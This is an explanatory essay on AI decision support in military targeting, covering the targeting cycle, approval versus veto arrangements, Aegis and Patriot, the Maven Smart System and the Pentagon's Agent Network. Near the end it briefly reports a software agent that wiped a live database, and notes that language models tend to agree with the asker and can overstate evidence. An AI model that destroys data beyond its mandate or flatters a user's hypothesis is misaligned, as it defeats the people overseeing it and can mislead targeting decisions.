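# AI Advice in Military Battle Management and the Human Authority to Overrule It

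## What a battle-management system is and how a recommendation reaches a commander

A battle-management system is the software and staff procedures that a military headquarters uses to combine reports from sensors and units, show the situation, and assign forces and weapons. Many current systems also recommend a target, a weapon to use against it, or a plan, which a human commander then accepts, changes or rejects. Armed forces usually present that last step as proof that people remain in control, but critics doubt that it proves much about who is deciding.

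The answer depends partly on how a headquarters works, because "the human" in that question is seldom one person.

### What commanders and their staffs decide

*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) starts from NATO's definition of command and control, which covers commanders' authority and activities in directing and coordinating forces. In practice, a commander decides what an operation must achieve, which targets matter most, what is off limits, how much risk is acceptable, and which of these decisions subordinates may make. The staff turns that guidance into plans and orders.

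The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public manual of US targeting doctrine, shows how a large headquarters divides the work. The intelligence directorate finds and describes possible targets. The operations directorate runs the current fight and manages the lists of targets that have passed review. The plans directorate develops and compares courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, where, and in what order. A civil-military section advises on protecting civilians. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when forces may fight. Under the joint commander, separate commanders for air, land and sea forces nominate targets and carry out the attacks.

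A decision-support system is software that gives a human analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself carry out the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists uses including identifying enemy forces, displaying information on maps, judging how likely a scenario is, and calculating what a weapon would do. The paper keeps the usual name but cautions that the word "support" assumes the machine strengthens the human's role, when in some cases the machine appears to weaken that role.

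The idea of a battle-management system is about seventy years old. The US air-defence system SAGE, which dates from the late 1950s, used reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States to track objects, and highlighted to its operators which defences could intercept them. The operators then gave the order, according to the think tank CNAS (2021), though SAGE could later send updates straight to the firing units. The US Navy began work on a smaller version for its fleets in 1956. Traditional tools of this kind follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output; Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. They have also spread from individual weapons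 into the planning and command of whole operations, according to Trabucco and Larsen. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a data platform that has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems by the Pentagon AI chief's count (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

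### The targeting cycle

Armed forces choose and attack targets through a staff process, the targeting cycle. The American version has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Staff identify possible targets, study them, check them against the commander's guidance and the law, and rank them.
3. Specialists work out which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect, and estimate the harm to civilians.
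4. The commander decides on the proposed list, and planners assign forces to it.
5. Units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Analysts assess the results and, where an attack failed, may recommend another.

The phases overlap, and the cycle runs at two speeds. Deliberate targeting deals with known targets, days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting takes hours or less and deals with targets that staff identify too late for deliberate targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target when the attack begins.

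Doctrine describes what a staff should do, which can differ from what a tired staff does. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any analysis of human control should center on actual targeting practice. The following case is invented, but its procedure comes from US doctrine, and it shows where software can now enter the process.

### One recommendation, from sensor to assessment

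Suppose a surveillance drone films six heavy trucks beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. Image-recognition software labels the trucks as military. A second program links them to intercepted radio traffic and residents' social media posts about night convoys, and flags the warehouse as a possible supply site for a missile unit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through another example of this kind of data fusion in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

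An intelligence analyst sees the proposal first. She is a reviewer, which here means anyone, from analyst to commander, who checks a recommendation before it is carried out. She can discard the detection or ask for more surveillance. If the building turns out to store medicines for a hospital, she can nominate it for the no-strike list, which names people and places that the law or the rules of engagement protect from attack.

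If she accepts the proposal, the warehouse needs a database record. US forces keep these records in the Modernized Integrated Database, which also holds the target lists and the no-strike lists. Software uses each entry's unique identifier to assemble an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with images, intelligence and legal notes. Errors in the entries therefore carry over into the folder. Because the database replicates across hundreds of nodes, an outdated entry can reach many headquarters at once. A designated organisation must keep each entry current, and correcting the entry can be enough to resolve the problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn of this danger for weather data. When such data pass from machine to machine, a user may not know whether a specialist ever reviewed them, and may make a decision based on expired information. A more automated replacement, MARS, was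 due to reach full capability in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, which calls the old database "manually intensive". The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) expects the two to run side by side for several years.

The warehouse is now one of several proposed targets. Analysts ask how much the missile unit depends on it and how quickly the enemy could replace it. The Marine Corps manual includes a table for these assessments, which scores factors such as criticality and vulnerability from 1 to 10. Software can also rank the targets. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian damage. Suppose the warehouse ranks fourth. The ranking also affects the other targets,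 since busy analysts may never open the entry in fortieth place.

A working group of intelligence and fires staff (the people who plan attacks) can hold the warehouse back for further study. The commander may also ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it, or check that the building is what the staff think it is. Under the joint doctrine, their answer clarifies the risk and uncertainty but does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

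The first formal check is validation. The commander, or a delegate with the authority to validate targets, assesses whether the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and can then add it to a target list, send it back, or nominate it for the no-strike list. Approval can also come with conditions. In an example from the Marine Corps manual, forces may not use a munition with a high dud rate against a target because many civilians pass by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff remind commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective, so that the staff need a different set of targets to get the same result.

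Specialists then match a weapon to the warehouse. For years, software has helped them by predicting damage from inputs such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. Planners normally want several solutions ranked by effectiveness. Newer systems can generate whole courses of action. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target prepares to move, and an analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in the area. The system generates one, reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of the harm to civilians. Trained and certified staff normally make the official estimate of civilian harm and can raise concerns about it. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

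The lawyer has by now reviewed both the target and the means of attack. The hardest legal question is usually proportionality, which is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The lawyer can object, and a sensible commander will listen, but under doctrine the lawyer only advises. That advice depends on judgements of the likely harm and the target's value, and software may already have shaped both.

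The joint commander normally receives a summary of a plan and a draft target list on which the warehouse is one line. Planners explain why they chose these targets. The commander approves the list, rejects it, or approves it with changes, and may delegate the task altogether. To overrule a recommendation is to reject or change it using one's authority as the responsible human, and this is the most visible place to do it. Nothing happens until a human approves, unlike in a veto arrangement, where the system acts unless a human says no in time. Time still matters, because a typical air plan takes shape over about three days and a headquarters usually has at least five daily air orders in progress at once, from early guidance to assessment. The commander can ask for the full folder on the warehouse, but could not do that for every line.

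An attack can still be stopped after it is approved. The order goes electronically to a flying unit, whose planners study the target again. Operations staff can redirect or cancel the mission, and someone must confirm before the attack that the target is what the order describes. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, perhaps because the missile unit has left, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. Dynamic targeting shortens many of these steps. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find, identify and attack a target in quick succession, after what the joint manual calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

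After the strike, analysts use new images and reports to judge whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. Software can sort the incoming reports into standard forms, and could propose a second strike. The analysts can disagree, and the responsible command must approve their assessment before it goes out. The approved assessment then updates the database automatically and becomes part of the evidence for the next recommendation.

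### Many reviewers, one source

In principle, then, many people could have saved the warehouse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class targeting automation as "decision support technology" and say that it does not replace human thinking. Commanders have also always depended on others to filter what they see, which is a fair reply to anyone alarmed by the commander's one-line view. A general without computers would still choose among options that subordinates had picked.

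Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the software makes a real difference because, although the human formally authorises the force, the system has structured the choice before the human gets involved. They add that its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

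A chain of reviewers protects well against mistakes when each reviewer has a separate way of noticing them. In the warehouse example, if the analyst, the weapons specialist, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the system's reading of the six trucks, they can all approve the same error. A human staff can also share a mistake, but a commander can at least ask an analyst why she believes the trucks are military.

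Reviewers can also trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, such as approving the strike because the screen showed high confidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated system's advice even when it is correct. This can also be dangerous, because the advice may be a warning. If a commander overrules a correct alert that families are sheltering in the warehouse, civilians may die. The number of recommendations that reviewers reject is therefore a poor measure of oversight by itself. A low number could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was really checking them.

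## How advising a commander differs from acting without one

A system that proposes a strike and a weapon that attacks on its own can use the same sensors and much of the same software. They differ in which parts of the job people keep. Engineers have worked on ways to describe how work is divided between people and machines since the 1970s, when many people still assumed that a system was either automated or not.

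### Levels and functions

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator and a computer could share control of remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels, which engineers now usually word roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
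2. The computer suggests many ways to do the task.
3. The computer ranks the options or narrows them to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out that option if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to say no, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
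9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts and takes no account of the human.

The aviation-safety site SKYbrary places decision-support tools for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5. Level 5 is a borderline case for military purposes, because the human's approval directly triggers the action. If a ship's officer approves a missile launch at level 5, the computer carries it out, whereas after a commander approves a strike on a warehouse, other people still have to plan it, fly it and confirm the target.

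A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In the warehouse example, software could spot the trucks (acquiring), link them to a missile unit (analysing), and rank the target and propose a munition (choosing) with almost no human involvement, while the attack still requires a commander and a pilot. It would be accurate to call such a system "advisory", but the label describes only the fourth function.

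Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. In the warehouse case, analysts who used to search for targets now check what the software has found, which requires different skills.

The levels are less useful for predicting how well people and machines will work together. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human-factors models were little help in predicting performance. A system's level therefore specifies who is allowed to do what, but predicting whether a person at level 5 will notice a bad recommendation requires separate evidence.

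### What happens if the human does nothing

Military writers more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they don't all define these terms the same way. In USNI Blog's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019), a human in the loop has a built-in means of control and a human on the loop has a means of override. In Cowen and Williams's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), the human on the loop controls only the planning of the automation, and the human in the loop can start or stop it. An operator who can press a stop button could therefore be "on the loop" under the first definition and "in the loop" under the second.

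The three arrangements are easier to tell apart by asking what happens if the human does nothing. Suppose a warship's radar detects a fast object heading towards the ship. Software tracks the object, classifies it as a hostile missile, calculates an intercept and selects a weapon. The three arrangements can be identical up to this point.

When a launch requires the officer's approval, the system waits and launches only if the officer says yes. It holds fire if the officer does nothing, whether the officer suspects the target is an airliner, needs more time, or is looking at another screen.

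Under a veto, the system launches the missile unless the officer stops it in time. Hesitation therefore has the same effect as consent, whereas if the system needed the officer's approval, the missile would not launch while the officer hesitated.

A fully autonomous system launches without waiting for anyone, so neither inaction nor an objection to a particular shot affects whether it fires. People still make decisions earlier, such as where to switch the system on and which kinds of object it may attack. In the War on the Rocks article *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) notes that US policy does not require a human in the loop. He wants to emphasise human judgment in authorising force before a weapon is deployed.

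The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon that a supervisor can only veto meets that definition, however alert the supervisor is, because it can fire without the supervisor's approval. On the ten-level scale, the boundary is between levels 5 and 6.

Suppose a system proposes 100 targets in a day, and 10 of them are mistakes, spread evenly. Reviewers have time to examine 40 and catch every mistake among them. If each attack needs their approval, forces attack 36 correct targets and no wrong ones, but leave 54 correct targets alone. If attacks go ahead unless reviewers veto them, forces also attack the 60 unexamined targets, for a total of 96 attacks, six of them wrongful. Under full autonomy, forces attack all 100, including the 10 mistakes. Whether the 54 missed targets under approval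 are worse than the six wrongful attacks under a veto depends on whether the targets are incoming missiles or buildings in a town.

### Aegis and Patriot

Armed forces have the longest experience of these choices in air defence. Aegis protects US warships and Patriot protects sites on land. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's study for the Naval War College, reports that the Pentagon considered merging the Army and Navy projects that led to them in the late 1960s, but decided that "complete commonality was not practical". The two services then developed quite different habits for using very similar systems.

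An Aegis crew programs the system in advance with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about the objects the radar detects. The rules can use an object's range, bearing, altitude, speed and course, whether it is in the air or on the surface, and its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. A simplified rule might treat an object as hostile if it is low, fast, inbound and gives no friendly reply. The radar can follow more than 100 objects at once. If one of them looks like an incoming missile, Aegis can calculate an intercept, choose a weapon and launch it without human intervention.

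The Navy deliberately interrupts that sequence before launch, both in the doctrine statements and with a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which can disable the vertical missile launchers. The Navy therefore normally runs Aegis as an approval system, although the same equipment could work under a veto. Operators Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons for this: they regard the decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's, and they do not fully trust the machine. They distrust it partly because they find it hard to tell how the rules interact, and partly because weather and coastlines can make a radar show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do.

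Montgomery thinks this caution could sink a ship. Her paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis to require permission to fire. When the alarm sounds, the crew have less than five seconds, and their defensive missiles have barely left the ship when the attacking missiles hit. The story illustrates her argument and doesn't show how often this would happen, but the time pressure is realistic, since a missile at Mach 3 covers about a kilometre every second.

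In Patriot's manual mode, the system detects and selects a target but holds fire unless the operator orders the attack. In its "auto-fire" mode, it attacks the selected target without an order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews could watch and intervene but generally let the system run, so they held a veto over its attacks. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel whose review Montgomery summarises, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. But in the first 30 days there were nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. After Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew, crews received orders not to use the fully automatic modes.

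That order changed what happened when an operator did nothing, but the radars and launchers stayed the same, so the hardware alone can't show whether a system is advisory. Montgomery attributes the two services' different habits to their missions. A Patriot battery guards a fixed area against a narrow set of threats, often with junior operators. An Aegis ship faces many kinds of threat from every direction, and one mistaken launch could start an international crisis.

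Supervising such a system is also difficult. John Hawley, who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, warned in a 2017 paper for CNAS that the role left to humans can be hard to prepare for and to perform.

### SIPRI's comparison

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, but AI decision support has had much less attention. Blanchard and Bruun compared the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), to see whether the same policies could cover both.

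Systems that advise a commander have much in common with weapons that act without one. Both change the human role in the use of force, and both move some decisions to an earlier stage, as when a developer defines what counts as a tank. Those that use AI share its weaknesses: poor data, opaque reasoning, vulnerability to deception, and failure in conditions the designers did not plan for. The same laws of war apply to both, and people remain responsible for the use of either.

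| | Autonomous weapon system | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Only the phase in which forces carry out attacks | Several phases, from finding targets to assessing damage |
| Role in the decision | Carries out a general decision that people made in advance | Informs a person who makes the particular decision |
| How an error causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Indirectly, if a person believes the output and acts on it |
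| Main worry about the user | The user may not foresee what the weapon will do | The user may rely too heavily on the output |
| Legal judgement | The user makes it before activation | The user makes it with help from the system |
| Legal review required for new weapons | Clearly applies | Unclear how far it applies |

The rows on error and legal judgement matter most for policy. Safeguards for an autonomous weapon include limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to shut it off. These help little when the danger is that a commander believes a false report. Blanchard and Bruun say safeguards against that danger have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

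They set out three options for governments. States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would use the expertise already there. But those talks are mostly neutral about technology and focus on the use of force itself, so they might neglect AI's particular problems or become too broad. States could start a separate process, but this would take time and money and might produce contradictory rules. Or they could take no specific approach and rely on general principles for military AI, which is flexible but likely to remain vague.

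The comparison does not favor any of the three options, and concludes that the evidence could justify any of them. It recommends only that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, reuse what they have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons, and fund research on the questions that debates about those weapons have missed.

### How advice turns into control

Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. In the example above, if the reviewers examine 40 proposals and then, tired and short of time, approve the other 60 unread, the result is the same 96 attacks as under a veto, six of them wrong, even though the official procedure still requires a human to approve each one.

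Control can start to shift from the commander to the system well before anyone is asked to approve a target. A system that filters information determines, in effect, which possible targets people consider. Reviewers can reject what appears on the screen, but they cannot easily notice what the filter left out. Some filtering is unavoidable because a headquarters collects far more data than people can read, and Blanchard and Bruun note that these systems are meant to simplify the picture. The risk can therefore arise even when a system works as its designers intended.

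*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and warns of framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. A commander shown three ranked plans can still pick the third, but choosing a plan the software never displayed takes more work because someone has to think of it first. The engineer Gregor Pavlin, speaking at an expert panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), said that when AI only detects objects in satellite images, its output passes through several people who can catch errors. But he saw "significantly less human buffer" when the machine selects the action.

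Defaults and deadlines matter more, because they can move a system from level 5 to level 6. A headquarters that finds its approval queue too slow might add a rule that any proposal above a certain confidence score goes ahead after ten minutes unless someone objects. The screen, software and reviewers stay the same, but for those proposals the reviewers now have a veto instead of having to give approval. A deadline can matter even where approval remains compulsory. At the same panel, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska observed that users will interact with a system very differently depending on whether they have one, three or five hours to decide.

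US doctrine may be moving in this direction. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of June 2026 reportedly kept the rule that humans initiate actions, but described a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. "Under human control" could mean that a human must approve each action or can only veto it, which would be a large difference. The public evidence is second-hand. Sputnik's *Pentagon to Allow AI a Greater Role in Future Military Target Selection* (2026, in Chinese) is a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reporting, which Life.ru's *Pentagon to Entrust AI with Choosing Targets in Future Wars* (2026, in Russian) traces to Bloomberg.

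The last change is a direct link to a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to real-time fire control, so that the AI can automatically cue a weapon for its user. A person may still have to fire, but the link removes the phone calls, second looks and separate orders that used to come between a recommendation and an attack, each of which was a chance to notice a mistake.

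For this reason some analysts want to redraw the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people look for autonomy in the drone, although the decision to strike is increasingly made by the software that directs it. The paper would count such software as an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This reasonably extends the existing test. But elsewhere the paper would cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only drafts a target list for a commander. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

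### The case for a sharp line

Others think the line between proposing and attacking is clear and worth defending. Klonowska drew it at the panel by what a system can do. A decision-making system can connect its data processing to the use of force, while a decision-support system needs a human to turn its output into action. Frank Whitworth, who directed the US agency that runs Maven, has taken the same position, calling the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

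The causal argument for this view is strong. A false recommendation hurts nobody until a person accepts and acts on it, while a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads to an attack unless something intervenes. There is also a legal argument. Someone who approves a strike on a particular warehouse has made a decision about that warehouse, and an investigator can ask what that person knew at the time. The user of an autonomous weapon may have approved only a type of target within a given area and period.

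Confusing advice with autonomous action can also lead to the wrong remedy. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. For example, the worry that a battlefield may change after a weapon is activated is central to autonomous weapons, but it has less force for a proposal that a commander can still review. Framing effects, by contrast, matter only if a person is reading the options.

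Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, explains that the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out decision support because in theory a human makes the decision. She objects that a human's presence does not guarantee real judgement. Klonowska doubts that anyone can separate the human's influence from the machine's once both have contributed to a decision.

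These positions are more compatible than they look. When an attack needs a person's approval, that person can prevent it by doing nothing. An armed force gives up something important when it moves from approval to veto, because doing nothing then lets the attack proceed. But the sharp line between approval and veto doesn't measure how likely the person is to spot a bad recommendation. It puts a lawyer who has three hours and the original video in the same category as an operator who has twenty seconds and a confidence score.

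## How current systems recommend targets

How much time and evidence a reviewer gets depends on the system. The Maven Smart System, the US platform that gathers sensor data and proposes targets, is the best documented. Most of the public evidence comes from the Pentagon, from Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds the system, and from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the programme in 2026. Think tanks and other journalists often draw on these same sources, so a figure repeated in several articles may come from a single interview.

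Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow attempt to find objects in drone video, because American forces were filming far more than their analysts could watch. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google, an early contractor, let its contract lapse after employees protested, and Palantir became the main partner. "Maven" now refers to the whole programme, including the image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the software interface through which staff use the models.

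In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, began testing the platform for targeting. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a rocket destroyed a tank at a live-fire exercise, the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

### From sensor to proposed target

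In 2024, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed its version of the system from 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. The feeds include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The system can also take in phone locations and social media posts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* (2024), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It puts all of this on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. He was describing the problem he had set out to solve, but the imbalance explains why staff wanted the system.

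Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as tanks and aircraft. Developers train these models on pictures that people have labelled, so that they learn which visual patterns match each label. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. When a model finds a match in new footage, it marks the object and assigns it a class and a confidence score. For example, it might label a shape in a car park "military truck" with a score of 0.82. That score applies only to the shape's classification and does not indicate who is using the truck, whether it is a lawful target, or who is standing next to it.

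A proposal can also start from a database record. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven compares open sources with classified ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, to identify potential targets before and during a war. A bunker that analysts recorded years ago could therefore become a proposed target even if no model has recently recognised it in an image.

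A recognition model can mistake a tractor for a missile launcher, while a record can be correct when an analyst writes it but wrong five years later. The latter reportedly happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026. Better image recognition will not correct an outdated record unless someone compares the record with a new image.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can then list targets of one type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare gives no formula for strategic importance, so an outsider can't tell how much of a target's rank comes from the commander's stated priorities and how much from patterns in the data.

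### What the reviewer sees

On the map, potential targets have yellow outlines, while friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike areas have blue ones. The colours make a crowded map readable, but they depend on the underlying records. A clinic that nobody has entered in the no-strike data presumably appears without a blue outline, just like a building that someone has checked and found to have no protected use.

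In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user works in one program to select a detection, compare the forces that could strike it, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff had previously been "literally moving detections left and right" between separate systems. Those transfers were slow and error-prone, but they also put each detection in front of another person.

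*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a process involving several groups of people in the version that the 18th Airborne Corps used, although the demonstrations can make it look as if one person does everything. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts. After they review the images, it carries a request to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command must approve the request before a strike. According to Vision of Humanity, an officer who reviews a recommendation can authorise the strike or forward the package for further approval.

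Approval is therefore a step in a digital workflow, which should make it fairly easy to establish who approved a strike and when. Probasco left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so it is less clear whether the system also records what the approver looked at. After a mistaken strike, an investigator would want that record to see whether the officer opened the original video or only the summary, and how long it was on the screen.

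Two reviewers may also see different information, because the system can restrict data and change its interface according to a user's role or clearance. This allows allies to work on the same platform, but a second reviewer may lack a report that would have raised a doubt.

CSIS believes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Manson is less sure. In GZERO Media's (2026) summary of her view, the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Neither gives a figure for how often reviewers catch errors. An officer in Manson's book described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, takes this as a sign that the gap between assisted and automated targeting is shrinking. That may be right, but a careful officer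 shown a series of clear pictures of tanks would do the same, so the anecdote shows that approval can be quick but not whether the officer's decisions were good.

### What language models have added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Staff could then question the system in ordinary English. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe one tool for analysing uploaded documents, another for building interactive assistants, and a third that lets users create, without writing code, functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

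Accounts differ on whether Claude recommends targets. Defense One reports that it does not do so directly and mainly helps to coordinate Maven's other models, many of which predate large language models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson likewise explains that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find the targets through computer vision. An international relations scholar and former naval intelligence officer describes a larger role for Claude in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), saying that Maven identifies potential targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and "decide on targets and priorities".

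These accounts are mostly consistent if finding a target and ranking it are treated as separate tasks. A language model can influence which truck the commander reads about first without recognising trucks itself. If it summarises forty reports in a paragraph, it also selects what to leave out. Manson adds that such models tend to agree with the person asking. A planner who asks why a warehouse might be a missile depot could get a stronger argument than the evidence supports.

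According to GZERO Media, Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites an anonymous official in her book for a fivefold gain, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both reports rely on Manson, so they do not confirm each other. It is also unclear whether "processing" a target means preparing a full folder for a lawyer or adding a line to a list.

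The Pentagon's relations with Anthropic broke down in early 2026, when the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Other AI companies have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, and Palantir says its software works with any of them. A new model may make different mistakes from the ones reviewers have learned to expect.

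### Agents that search without being asked

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of software agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks for a user). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the network with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

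With the older tools, an analyst usually opens a feed or asks a question. An agent that searches continuously also has to choose which developments to bring to a commander, and a human may never learn about the ones it leaves out. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In Parasuraman and colleagues' model, people keep the last function, carrying out the action, but the three before it could still be highly automated.

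In its announcement, the department buying the product promises testing throughout development and fielding but gives no results, so the speed is still only a promise. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports several doubts. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform while answering, and that the model will make things up as a result. That argument is weaker for agents, which can work in many steps and call on other software. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, worries more about a confident, unsupervised agent, and cites a company whose agent wiped a live database.

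Many defence offices are now building their own agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. A commander could then receive a recommendation that has passed through several agents, each built by a different office. Before overruling it, the commander would need to know where the original claim behind it came from.

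### How often the recognition is right

In the best-known accuracy figures, which date from 2024, Maven recognised objects correctly in about 60 percent of test cases, compared with 84 percent for the 18th Airborne Corps's human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training images came largely from deserts and that the system did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* suggests the drop can be large, reporting that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems.

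If a model with a 60 percent success rate correctly labels 60 of the 100 tanks in an area, it may have missed the other 40 or labelled some of them as lorries. This does not mean that 40 percent of its proposed targets are wrong, because the rate does not measure how many lorries it labelled as tanks, which is the error that puts civilians in danger. Reviewers can catch a false label by looking at the image, but a tank that the model missed may never appear on their screen.

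The gap between 60 and 84 percent suggested that human review was worthwhile. An analyst who looked at the original image before accepting the label had a good chance of noticing a model error.

Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. During the first months of the war in Ukraine, staff collected new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. An accuracy figure therefore describes one version of a model in one place. Someone must also notice when accuracy declines, which is easier over a training range than in a country where nobody can go and check what an object was.

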